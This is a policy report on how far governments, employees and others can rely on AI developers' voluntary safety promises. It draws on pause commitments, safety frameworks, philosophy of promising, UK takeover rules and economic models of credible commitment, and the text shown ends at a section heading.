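# How far to rely on AI developers' promises about their future conduct

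## What AI developers promise, and who relies on it

Companies that build advanced AI systems often announce how they will behave. They say they will test a model before releasing it, publish what they find, or stop work if a model becomes too dangerous to handle, and other people make plans based on these promises. The British government did so in February 2024, when it held off from legislating on the most powerful AI systems. Its reasons, given in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation government response* (2024), were that all seven companies ministers had written to had published their safety policies, and that leading developers had pledged to give the AI Safety Institute, a new public testing body, priority access to their systems. Computer Weekly reported that ministers would consider legislating only if they were "not sufficiently confident" that every relevant company would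 carry out its voluntary measures effectively, and if existing law could not deal with the risks.

British ministers held off on binding AI law partly because of the companies' promises and partly because they feared writing the wrong rules too early. They admitted that commercial incentives may not always match the public good. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected that without binding law Britain would depend on the goodwill of companies such as Microsoft, Google and Meta. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, wanted ministers to say how they would check whether the companies were keeping their promises.

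In early December 2026, Britain was still putting international agreement ahead of a law of its own, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Two weeks earlier, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) had listed what the country lacked, including statutory powers of access to models, independent verification of safety claims, and a power to stop.

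This is reliance, which means acting on the expectation that a developer will do what it said, and being worse off if it doesn't. Britain has avoided a premature law if the companies keep their word, but if they break it, Britain has lost nearly three years in which it could have closed the gaps on the committee's list.

### Frameworks and if-then commitments

In this report, a developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains and releases advanced AI models. The UK government defined frontier models as general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of today's most advanced systems, so a promise about "frontier models" covers different systems each year.

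Developers make most of their detailed promises in safety frameworks, which are published policies on testing for dangerous capabilities and on what the developer will do if it finds them. Anthropic wrote one, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. Some governments have since begun to require such documents by law.

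The early frameworks were built around if-then commitments. If a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay its work if it needs time to build them. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to devise these policies and later joined Anthropic, discusses this approach in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). For example, a developer tests whether its new model could give real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. If it could, the developer must have filters that block such answers, and must protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run). If the filters are not ready, the developer waits. This promise to wait is called a pause commitment, and without it the rest would be only a list of good practices.

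Conditional commitments were attractive because they required nothing of a developer unless AI became dangerous, so even people who doubted this would happen could agree to them. But because all the sacrifices lay in the future, nobody could learn much about a developer's resolve from its willingness to sign. Some drafters foresaw trouble and suggested escape clauses, which free the developer from its commitment in named circumstances. Karnofsky's sample clause would apply when a rival not bound by the commitments came close to building more capable models.

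### The rounds of public pledges

Developers have also made promises jointly, usually at a government's invitation. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI gave the White House eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the signers' compliance in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* and noted that the scope changed between July and September 2023. The July text covered only models more powerful than the industry's best, so a company well behind the leaders had promised nothing about its next model. The September text covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

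At the Seoul summit of 2024, companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish safety frameworks. The Paris Call followed on 9 November 2026, and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) cites the Seoul commitments as groundwork. Accounts of who signed differ. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, while Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. LaCasse reported on 4 December, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (2026), that Google did sign the next set, the ten Dumfries House Principles, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia.

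### Six kinds of promise

Anthropic's 2023 framework committed it to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build bigger models outran its ability to follow its own safety procedures. Sarah Myers West expresses the common understanding of this in the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, saying that the company would stop building its tools if it believed it could no longer control them. After Anthropic withdrew the commitment in February 2026, a commenter called aysja wrote that many people had relied on it, some in choosing careers. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this, but he had seen surprisingly little detail about who had promised what and who had acted on it. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), conceded that the framework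 "definitely played some role" in recruitment.

There is some evidence that employees rely on developers' promises, but not much, and taking the job does not prove it. When the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained why he was joining Anthropic, he wrote that he wished he were more confident that the company would drop out of the race if that became the right choice. Employees who did count on such a promise lose some years of their careers, and perhaps a good deal of money, if it is broken. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the dangers of AI, left two months before his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

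Rivals and campaigners also rely on pause commitments. If those commitments are broken, a company that slowed down because it expected others to do the same falls behind, and campaigners lose time. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, guesses that about 60% of the talent and money in AI safety went into plans built around conditional commitments and could have gone into pressing for direct regulation instead. Karnofsky doubts that the share was more than half.

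**Testing.** The first White House commitment was to red-team models, which means having people attack them to find dangerous behaviour. Signers of the Paris Call agreed to support independent evaluation, though only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments rely on these promises most, because many cannot compel a developer to hand over a model. The UK's AI Safety Institute, for example, began as a testing body with no regulatory powers. If a developer withholds a model or supplies it late, officials may learn what it can do only when everyone else does. Business customers also rely on these promises, since few could test a model for dangerous capabilities themselves.

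**Disclosure.** Developers have promised to publish what their models can do, where they fail and what risks they carry. Anthropic (2026) promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Investors, customers, journalists and outside researchers use such reports to judge a developer's other promises. If the developer withholds bad news, these readers may unknowingly go on relying on a testing promise that it has already broken.

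**Spending on safety.** The companies that signed the White House commitments agreed to "empower" their trust and safety teams and to advance safety research. Such promises can change what people work on. Karnofsky says that Anthropic's researchers prioritized their filters against weapons questions largely because of pressure from the framework. Safety researchers rely on these promises when they choose an employer, and foundations and governments rely on them when they leave a line of research to the companies. If the companies don't follow through, that research goes undone, and outsiders may take a long time to notice because "empower" is so vague.

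Security also depends largely on money and effort, and Habryka describes people with no connection to Anthropic relying on its security commitment. He used to warn those who wanted America to beat China to powerful AI that China would simply steal the weights. They answered that Anthropic had committed to stopping such thefts, so it must be possible. On Habryka's account, they chose a strategy based on a company's security target, and the strategy fails if the company misses that target.

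**Limits on use.** A developer may promise to restrict who uses its models and for what. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that companies that once broadly prohibited military work have since sought it; Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, pointed to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, among others. An employee who joined because of such a ban can resign if the company drops it, but cannot take back the work already done. The people a military system is used against may lose the most, though they never chose to rely on the promise.

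**Governance promises** concern who will hold power over the developer's decisions. A developer may promise an independent board, an outside reviewer, or a protected channel for staff who raise concerns. Founders sometimes rely on these promises too. According to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, Demis Hassabis turned down higher offers for DeepMind and sold it to Google because Google promised an ethics board, but Google did not keep the promise. When a governance promise fails, other promises tend to fail too, because the board or reviewer was supposed to make the company keep them.

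### Five ways a promise fails

Suppose a developer promises to pause, a government leaves the matter out of its law, and the developer then goes ahead. The government is equally exposed whatever the developer's reason, but it needs to know the reason to judge what to expect of that developer's next promise and of other developers' promises.

The developer may never have meant to pause. If so, its promise carries no information, and the government should predict its conduct from its interests alone. But insincerity is hard to prove, and there is no sharp line between it and ordinary exaggeration. Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the framework bound the company irrevocably, although the text always allowed revision. Thomas accepts that many employees, himself included, made the commitments sound firmer than they were, and calls this poor judgement.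 Someone who overstates a promise may believe every word of it, so the listener is better off relying on the written terms than on how convinced the speaker seems.

A sincere developer can also change its mind even when its circumstances barely change. Habryka compares this to a website owner who assures a user that the privacy policy forbids passing on private messages, then a week later invokes a clause that allows changes to the policy and passes them on. Forecasting this kind of failure requires looking at how easily the developer can rewrite the promise and how long it has to reconsider, so a promise about next month's release is safer than one about a model three generations away.

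Developers may also abandon a promise because circumstances change, such as when a rival catches up or political support for regulation fades. Anthropic gave reasons of this kind for its 2026 revision. Unlike the other reasons, such a change affects every developer at once. Suppose three developers each have a 30% chance of abandoning a pause commitment. If their reasons are unrelated, the chance that all three abandon it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or under 3%. If all three would give way to the same competitive pressure, the chance is close to 30%. A government that feels safe because several companies have made the same promise may therefore be much less safe than it thinks.

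Sometimes a developer turns out to be unable to keep its promise. Anthropic employees told Habryka that the company was aiming for security against state-backed hackers and would pause if it could not achieve it. He told them at the time that the goal was out of reach. In 2026 Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged the highest standard of security "currently not possible". A competent outsider can predict such a failure years ahead without judging the developer's honesty. But often the developer could keep the promise if it gave up something else. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to reach that level of security in time except by pausing development, potentially for years, or by something equally drastic, and he thought this would be a mistake for Anthropic. The company could therefore have kept the promise only by giving up its place in the race.

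Finally, the people who made the promise may lose control of the company. A reader of Carlsmith's post asked whether investors would simply replace Anthropic's chief executive if he tried to leave the race. The reader believed that a trust with no financial stake controlled most board seats, but that a large enough majority of shareholders could amend the trust and then change the board. The current leaders' sincerity does not protect against this risk, so the useful evidence is in voting rights, charters and the terms of any sale.

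Real cases involve a mix of these causes, and the people involved disagree about how much each one mattered. A developer that has changed its mind has a motive to say that circumstances changed, because people will blame it less. One partial check is whether it could have foreseen those circumstances when it made the promise. Competition between AI companies, for instance, was already plain in 2023.

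## Reading the statement: prediction, intention, goal, commitment or obligation

Anyone going by the written terms of a statement must first work out what kind of statement it is. Suppose a minister asks a developer whether outside experts will test its next model before release. "We expect so" is a prediction. If the tests never take place, the developer was mistaken but broke no promise. "We plan to arrange it" is a stated intention, meaning that the developer has decided, for now, to arrange the tests. "We aim to arrange it" is a goal, which the developer is working towards without saying that it will succeed. "We will arrange it, and you can count on that" is a commitment, because the developer invites the minister to act on its word and to blame it if nothing follows. If the developer signs a contract with a testing body that could take the developer to court, it has a binding obligation.

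Each of these answers leaves the developer less free than the one before, but the later ones are not always more likely to come true. A developer that has booked the testers and predicts that they will start on Monday gives the minister better evidence than one that commits to testing a model it will build in three years. A commitment gives the developer a reason to do what it said even after its other reasons have gone, and it gives someone grounds for complaint if the developer doesn't. Philosophers have long argued about how strong that reason is, mostly with individual people in mind.

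### How long an intention lasts

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Michael Bratman gives two reasons why people form intentions in advance instead of waiting to decide. They may not have time to deliberate when the moment comes, and they need to coordinate each plan with their other plans and with other people's. Someone who intends to fly home on Sunday can arrange for a spouse to meet the plane. This would not work if the traveller reopened the question every hour, so an intention has to resist reconsideration, to some extent even when new information arrives.

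Donald Davidson compared an intention to an "interim report" on what looks best given present beliefs, with no general reason to act on it once those beliefs prove wrong. Bratman thinks this overlooks the drawbacks of reconsidering. In his example, someone has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and finds on arrival that the tickets cost more than expected. Reconsidering would take time and might upset other arrangements. If switching would bring only a small improvement, it can be reasonable to buy the ticket, even if the person would have chosen the concert after reconsidering. Reconsidering is worthwhile if the improvement is large enough to outweigh the time and disruption. And a person who comes to believe that the plan is impossible has to reconsider.

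An AI company that intends to publish its test results in a certain format will probably do so, because nobody gains much by reopening the matter. An intention to pause is different. A pause could lose the company months of revenue and its lead over rivals, while reconsidering it takes a few meetings. Almost any relevant change in the facts will therefore make reconsidering worthwhile, so the ordinary stability of intentions protects a pause very little. It protects a pause more if the company has built other plans around it, and a listener can look for such plans, such as a budget for outside testers or a release schedule with room for delay.

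### What a promise adds

The traveller can change her mind about Sunday without anyone's permission, unless she promised her spouse that she would come. T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), explains this difference by the assurance a promise gives. The promiser knows that another person wants to be sure of something and deliberately assures them of it. She then owes them the action itself, unless they release her or she has a special justification for not doing it.

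When a developer makes a promise to the world at large, no identifiable person receives it, so no one can release the developer from it. In practice the company releases itself by publishing a new version. If the promise was made to a named party, such as a testing institute, there is at least someone the developer would have to ask for release.

Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace saw a risk of circularity in Scanlon's account, because listeners have reason to feel assured only if the speaker is already under an obligation, yet the obligation is supposed to come from the assurance. Encarnacion (2014), in *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising*, proposed a revision to remove that risk, and objected that Scanlon's own version wrongly implies that some people cannot make binding promises. That implication would be awkward, because a developer could escape new obligations by breaking its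 promises so often that nobody believed the next one. On a simple assurance view, a promise that assures nobody creates no obligation.

Annette Baier and Katherine Hawley considered the listener's side. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Baier recalled that Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. For Baier, trust goes beyond reliance because it depends on the other person's goodwill. Hawley replaced goodwill with commitment in *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014). On her account, trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it.

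Hawley's version suits companies better, since an outsider can check more easily whether a company has made a commitment than whether it bears anyone goodwill. It also separates relying on a developer's behaviour from holding it to a commitment. If a developer tests its models because customers insist on it, ministers can rely on the testing as Kant's neighbours relied on his regular walks. That may be quite safe while the customers keep insisting, but if they stop and the developer then stops testing, ministers have no grievance unless it had committed to continue.

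### Promising against the evidence

A developer may consider promising something that companies in its position often fail to do. Marušić (2013), in *Promising against the Evidence*, argues that people can make such promises responsibly. When an action is up to us, he says, our reasons for doing it help determine whether it is rational to believe we will do it. His main example is a person who considers promising to wait for a lover leaving for war, knowing that many people break such promises.

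D'Cruz and Kalef (2015), in *Promising to Try*, disagree. They hold that a responsible person who sees a significant chance of failure will usually promise only to try. A friend with an unreliable car does better to say "I'll try to meet your train" than to promise, because the traveller then knows to make other arrangements. If the lover has a plan that makes her likelier than most to stay faithful, or private evidence that she is, her promise does not go against the evidence. If she has neither, they think she should not invite anyone to depend on her.

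Marušić distrusts promises to try because it is unclear what would count as keeping them. That worry has some force when a company makes the promise. D'Cruz and Kalef themselves give the example of a car salesman who takes a deposit and promises only to "try" to hold the car until Monday. Nothing outside his control threatens the deal, so saying "try" is just a way to avoid committing himself. But an Olympic athlete who promises her daughter only to try for gold is being honest, since other competitors may be faster.

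To apply this contrast to a developer's hedge, a reader can ask what prevents a firm promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, contains both kinds of hedge. Anthropic expects its protections against weapons misuse to keep meeting its recommended standard, but it gives no guarantee because attackers adapt, which makes this hedge like the athlete's. Anthropic also says that it cannot commit to following its recommendations for the whole industry unilaterally. It could delay its models, but it thinks that pausing while others go on might leave the world less safe. This is closer to another of D'Cruz and Kalef's cases, in which a piano student won't promise to practice three hours every day because other things matter to her too. Her teacher may dislike the answer but now knows not to plan a recital around her.

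### When the speaker is a company

Marušić's defence depends on the action being up to the speaker, but a company's later conduct is only partly up to whoever speaks for it today. The lover in Marušić's example will be the same person when the temptation comes, whereas a developer's present leaders may have lost control of the company by the time its promise is tested. If the group behind a promise has a 15% chance of losing control each year, its chance of still being in charge after three years is about 61% (0.85³), however sincere its members are.

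A minister deciding whether to legislate owes the public the best available forecast of what a company will do. Marušić said in an interview with 3:16 AM that there is something wrong with looking at people as objects of prediction. That may well be true between lovers, but a minister has no such relationship with a company.

Companies can keep their intentions stable in ways that individuals can't. Bratman explains the stability of intentions largely by habit, but a company can use procedures instead. It can require a board vote to change a policy, assign particular staff to carry it out, or sign a contract that remains binding after the signatory's career ends.

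### Eight questions, in order

A statement's weight depends partly on who makes it and with what authority. A policy that a board has approved carries more weight than an executive's remark in an interview, which carries more than an employee's. A joint declaration needs a further check, because its signers may interpret the agreed words differently.

A developer may make statements of different strength in the same document. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic says that it "will publish" regular Risk Reports, which is a commitment. It describes the targets in a companion document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, as public goals and "not hard commitments". Its industry-wide recommendations are things it hopes everyone will do. A claim that Anthropic "promised" a measure in this policy is therefore hard to interpret unless it cites the passage.

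The statement should specify what action will follow, clearly enough that a stranger could tell whether it has happened. Anthropic says it will make "a significant effort" to match a rival's safeguard if the safeguard is markedly better and Anthropic could match it at similar cost, but that it will not necessarily delay anything. Observers could disagree about whether an effort was significant.

*By when?* A promise without a date is hard to break, because the developer can always say that it has not kept it yet.

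A promise may apply only under conditions that the developer is unlikely ever to confirm. For example, one of Anthropic's commitments to delay applies when the company has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop a comparably capable model. But rivals keep their projects secret, and Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether such a scenario applies.

*Who decides whether the condition is met?* At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision on development plans. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of investors, must also approve the Risk Report when a comparison with rivals' risks plays a major part in the decision to go ahead. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's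 leadership approves or rejects them, with oversight from a board committee.

*Who may amend the text, and with what notice?* Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting the Trust, and the company publishes the new text on or before the day it takes effect, so it may give no advance notice. Its change log lists eight revisions between October 2024 and July 2026. Revisions can strengthen or weaken the requirements. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust power to request outside reviews of its Risk Reports. In July it narrowed the group of staff who must receive the fully unredacted reports from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people.

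*Which escape clauses apply?* They may appear in an appendix, a definition, or a phrase such as "where appropriate", so this question comes last, after the reader has read the whole text.

The table applies these questions to four statements. The first is Anthropic's commitment to delay when it is in the lead. The second is OpenAI's statement of what it would do if a model reached "Critical", the level at which a model could cause severe harm in a qualitatively new way. The third is from Google DeepMind, which wrote when it published its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 that it aimed to implement the framework fully by early 2025. The fourth is the Paris Call's passage on independent evaluation.

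| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who speaks? | The company, in a policy whose changes its board approves | The company, in its safety framework | The company, launching its safety framework | Governments and companies jointly |
| Verb | "Will delay" | "Halt" | "Aim" | Agree to support |
| Action | Delay development and deployment until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Halt further development | Implement the framework fully | Support independent evaluation |
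| By when? | When the condition arises | When the condition arises | Early 2025 | No deadline |
| Condition | Its model can automate AI research, and no rival will soon have one like it | A model reaches Critical before OpenAI has specified safeguards for that level | None | "Where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Who decides? | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on internal advice | The company | The phrase names no one |
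| Who may amend? | The board, after consulting the Trust; notice can be nil | The company, which reviews its risk categories periodically | The company, which expected the framework to evolve | The phrase sets no procedure |
| Escape clauses | Lapses when Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead | A separate clause on rivals | The verb allows for falling short | "Where appropriate" |
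| Kind of statement | Conditional commitment | Conditional commitment | Goal with a date | Commitment with little fixed content |

"Halt" is the strongest verb in the table, but it is unclear when the halt would end. OpenAI wrote that it would halt until it had "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, the halt ends when OpenAI has specified them. Elsewhere, the framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, so the fairer reading is that the safeguards must also work. A government relying on the halt should ask OpenAI which reading it accepts.

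Google DeepMind's statement uses the weakest verb of the four, but it is the easiest to check because it names a date and has no conditions. The Paris Call gives a listener the least basis for relying on its signers, because a signer could decline every outside test and say that none had been appropriate.

### How British takeover rules separate the kinds

The Takeover Panel, which regulates bids for public companies in the UK, has required companies to sort their statements in this way for more than a decade. It tightened its rules after a dispute over a chocolate factory.

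In September 2009, the American food company Kraft was preparing a bid for Cadbury, which planned to close its Somerdale factory in Somerset. Kraft said it believed it could keep the factory open. A week after its offer closed, Kraft announced that it could not, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2024). The BBC's *Kraft criticised over Cadbury factory pledge* reported the loss of 400 jobs and the move of production to Poland.

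The Panel accepted that Kraft had honestly believed what it said, but criticised the company for having no reasonable basis for that belief, because Kraft did not know how far Cadbury had got with closing the factory. *Kraft rapped for Cadbury takeover*, published by TheBusinessDesk, quotes the ruling at length. On the night of 18 January 2010, Cadbury's managers told Kraft that the closure was well advanced and that people and equipment were already moving out. Kraft did not ask for further details. The Panel concluded that a company must have reasonable grounds for a statement of intention as well as sincerely believing it, and later wrote this requirement into its rules.

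The Panel went further after Pfizer's abandoned approach to AstraZeneca in 2014, which prompted a new review, according to CMS Law-Now's *Takeover promises* (2014). Until then, the Takeover Code had a single rule requiring companies to comply with their statements of intention. The Takeover Panel's *Post-Offer Undertakings and Intention Statements* (2014) split such statements into two classes. The Panel wanted to make the status of each statement clear to shareholders and others, to have better tools for enforcing voluntary commitments, and to let companies make informative statements about their intentions. The new rules took effect in January 2015.

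A *post-offer undertaking* is a commitment about what a company will do after the bid. Rule 19.5, as the Takeover Panel (2023) sets it out, requires the company to consult the Panel first, label the statement as an undertaking, and give a date or period. The terms must be precise and open to objective assessment, and must not depend on the company's own judgement. The company must report to the Panel at least once a year, and the Panel can make it pay for an independent supervisor. The company may depart from the undertaking only under a condition it stated at the start, and only if the Panel consents beforehand. It must not bring about that condition itself.

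Several respondents to the 2014 consultation wanted broader exceptions. The Panel ruled out exceptions for a "material change of circumstances", for directors' duties to their company, and for unspecified events beyond anyone's control. A company may include an exception for events that the Panel agrees have made the promised action impossible, but not for events that only make it harder. The Panel also refused to let companies promise only "all reasonable efforts", because they don't have to give an undertaking at all.

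Rule 19.6 requires a *post-offer intention statement* to be accurate when the company makes it and to rest on reasonable grounds. If the company changes course within twelve months, or another period it named, it must consult the Panel and normally has to announce what it did and why. At the end of the period, it must publicly confirm whether it did what it said. Changing course is not itself a breach, as Conventus Law (2016) explained, but the Panel can punish a company whose statement was inaccurate or lacked reasonable grounds when made.

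These rules remain in use. The buyer of Alliance Pharma published its twelve-month confirmation in May 2026 (DBAY Advisors, *Confirmation of post offer intention statements*, 2026). The Panel proposed amendments to the Code that summer, but Baker McKenzie's summary (2026) lists none to either rule.

Bidders have mostly preferred intention statements to undertakings, which are stronger. The In-House Lawyer's *State your intentions* found undertakings in only a handful of takeovers, including SoftBank's purchase of the chip designer ARM and the contested bids for GKN and Sky. Many bidders also said as little as they could in their intention statements. HSF Kramer describes a common formula in which the bidder says it has not seen enough of the target to form a detailed strategy and will work one out later. In 2024 the Panel announced it would no longer accept a statement that only promises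 a later review, because it expects a bidder to have some plan for a company it is trying to buy.

Most pause commitments would probably fail the test for an undertaking. Anthropic's commitment lapses if the company stops believing that it has a significant lead, and Rule 19.5 excludes this sort of private judgement. In the company's defence, its commitment is harder to define than a promise to keep a factory open, because Anthropic says that it cannot yet specify in advance which tests would show that a model had become dangerous. Rule 19.6 would suit such cases quite well. A developer could state its intention and its grounds, announce any change with reasons, and report at a fixed date on what it had done.

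The Panel also decided that a bidder's undertaking continues to bind the bidder if someone later buys it, but that an undertaking by the target company does not bind a new owner unless the new owner adopts it. Anyone relying on a developer that might be taken over should ask whether its promises would bind a new owner.

### What listeners were allowed to believe

Kraft's spokesman, Marc Firestone, maintained that the company "never made a promise or a commitment" about Somerdale, only a "statement of belief". He was right about the wording, but the BBC captioned its photograph of the factory "Kraft broke its promise", and workers who feared for their jobs could easily have heard a promise too. Whether speakers are responsible for such impressions matters a good deal in AI, where employees have sometimes described their company's policy to outsiders in firmer terms than the text supports.

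There is a fair argument for holding companies to the text alone. A company cannot control what every listener infers, and if it had to answer for every inference, its lawyers would stop it from saying anything useful. Anyone could also have read the text. The argument is stronger when the listener is a government with its own lawyers than when it is a job applicant who hears about the policy from a future colleague.

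Scanlon holds that, even without making a promise, people must take due care not to lead others into false expectations when those others stand to lose heavily by relying on them. Someone who has created such an expectation, even by carelessness, must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss, and a timely warning may be enough. On this view Kraft owed the workers some care before it spoke and prompt word once it learned in January how far the closure had gone, but it did not have to keep the factory open. A developer that knows people are making career or policy decisions because they read too much into its framework would likewise owe them a correction, though not necessarily the conduct they expected. The duty is stronger if the company gained from the misreading, for instance by recruiting people who would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

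The Takeover Code takes a similar approach. Rule 19.3 requires companies to avoid statements that are accurate but may mislead. Each time a company mentions an undertaking again, it must repeat its conditions or say where to find them. The Panel warns executives that an impression is very hard to alter after an interview, and places most of the responsibility on the person interviewed. If a company's representative says something that sounds like a commitment, the Panel can require the company to clarify the statement's status or withdraw it.

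People who deal with an AI developer can write to ask whether the company stands behind an employee's remark and which passage of its published policy contains it. If the company will not confirm the remark in writing, they should not rely on it in their plans.

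## What will press against the promise when it falls due

Confirming a promise in writing makes clear what a company promised, but the company still has to keep it. Before the promise falls due, the company benefits from it, as officials leave the subject out of a bill, researchers take jobs, and customers sign contracts. By the time it falls due, the company already has those benefits, and only the burden of keeping the promise remains. According to *Credible Commitments*, a set of university lecture notes, a promise burdens the person who makes it if it succeeds, whereas a threat does so if it fails.

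This is the commitment problem, in which a party wants to make a promise now but will have reason to break it later, and others can foresee this. The problem hurts sincere developers too, because cautious listeners will discount their promises along with everyone else's.

### Plans that stop being best

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that even a wise and well-informed government has this problem. Suppose a government wants nobody to live on a flood plain and announces that it will never build levees there. If people believed it, they would build elsewhere. But they can see that once houses are there, levees will be worth the money, so they build, and the government pays for them. Patents create a similar temptation. Once someone has invented a new product, the public gains if everyone may copy it, but if a government cancelled patents for that reason, there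 would soon be few new inventions.

This problem arises even if the government weighs the whole future correctly every time it decides. People chose where to build based on what they expected the government to do, and by the time it decides about the levees, it can no longer influence that choice. A developer's leaders can likewise decide carefully and in good faith at every step and still abandon the promise that persuaded a minister to wait.

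In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling described a remedy, which is to change one's own incentives in advance. He imagined a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. Saying that he won't pay more won't convince the seller. An enforceable bet with a third party could, if the buyer forfeits $5,000 should he pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can see that he would walk away. The weakness, Schelling noted, is that the seller may pay the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. An AI developer's promise is weaker still if its board can amend its safety framework, because no third party has to agree to the change.

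Legal liability can bind a company as the bet binds the buyer. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) described the "right" to be sued as the power to make a promise, since it lets a company borrow money or do business with people it might harm. He also warned that any loophole the other side can see makes a threat less credible, and the same goes for escape clauses in promises.

Binding oneself is risky because circumstances may change and make the promised action a mistake. Semafor reported that when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, a board member preferred more flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". That flexibility may be worth having, but Schelling's buyer gave it up to convince the seller.

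### When costless talk tells a listener something

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can enforce or verify it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that a listener can still learn from such talk, and learns more when the two sides want similar things.

In an example with invented numbers, a developer knows how dangerous its model is on a scale from 0 to 1. A minister, who thinks every value equally likely, will set restrictions to match the average danger consistent with what the developer says. The developer wants restrictions 0.1 lighter than the danger warrants, so the minister won't believe an exact figure. But the minister can believe "low" or "high" if both sides understand "low" to cover everything up to 0.7. The minister then sets restrictions at 0.35 for "low" and 0.85 for "high". A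 developer whose model scores 0.8 would like restrictions of 0.7, and since 0.85 is closer to that than 0.35, it admits that the danger is high. If the developer wanted restrictions 0.25 lighter, no dividing line would make its answer believable, and the minister would learn nothing.

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives two tests for statements about what the speaker will do, such as promises. A statement is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if the listener's belief gives the speaker a reason to carry it out. "I'm off to Eatery 2", said to a friend who wants to have dinner together, passes both tests. A developer's promise to a minister that it will pause normally passes neither. The developer would like the minister to believe the promise whether or not it means to pause, and the minister's belief gives it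 no further reason to do so.

In the laboratory experiments in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2009), messages became less informative as the interests of sender and receiver diverged, as this theory predicts, but senders consistently revealed more of the truth than it allows for. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range of cases, from those where lying has no consequences for the speaker to those where lying is impossible. A developer's promise usually falls between these extremes, because breaking it may trouble the consciences of those responsible, damage the company's reputation or lead to a lawsuit.

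### A rule for predicting performance

One rule brings these costs together. A developer performs, meaning that it does what it promised, if

m + q(R + L) ≥ C

C is what the developer gives up by keeping the promise, and m is the value it places on keeping it for its own sake. q is the chance that others notice a failure and can prove it. R and L are the reputational and legal losses that would follow. The rule multiplies R and L by q because the developer suffers them only if it is caught. It doesn't multiply m by q, because a developer that cares about keeping its word does so even if nobody is watching.

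The table applies the rule to a pause in invented units, with m = 1 and R = 2 throughout.

| Situation | q | L | m + q(R + L) | If C = 5 | Chance of performing if C is anywhere from 2 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | Breaks the promise | 0% |
| Better detection | 0.9 | 0 | 2.8 | Breaks the promise | 10% |
| Legal penalty | 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 | Breaks the promise | 19% |
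| Both | 0.9 | 3 | 5.5 | Performs | 44% |

Better detection alone adds 0.8 to the total and the legal penalty alone adds 1.5, but together they add 3.5, because better detection also makes the penalty more likely to apply. Without a penalty, the total would reach only 3 even if detection were certain.

Outsiders rarely know C, so in the last column they are assumed to consider every value from 2 to 10 equally likely. Partial improvements then help, because the cost may turn out to be low. But even with both improvements, the developer is more likely to break the promise than to keep it.

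*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that a company cannot credibly promise to maintain safety standards without external enforcement. This claim is too strong for promises that cost little to keep, though it fits promises to pause much better. At the starting point in the table, the developer would still publish a report that cost it 1.5.

Vague wording and secrecy both lower q. Schelling noted that a party can pledge its reputation only if others will learn both what it offered and what it finally did. If the developer is the judge of its own thresholds, it can avoid the consequences of crossing one by not declaring that it has.

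Schelling also suggested dividing a large promise into small ones. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross provided the other does, both may hold back. They can instead give in small instalments, each stopping if the other stops. A developer that would refuse to pause for five months and lose 5 might pause for one month and lose 1, then do the same again to protect its reputation. This works less well towards the end, when the developer has less future trust to lose.

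### Rivals close behind

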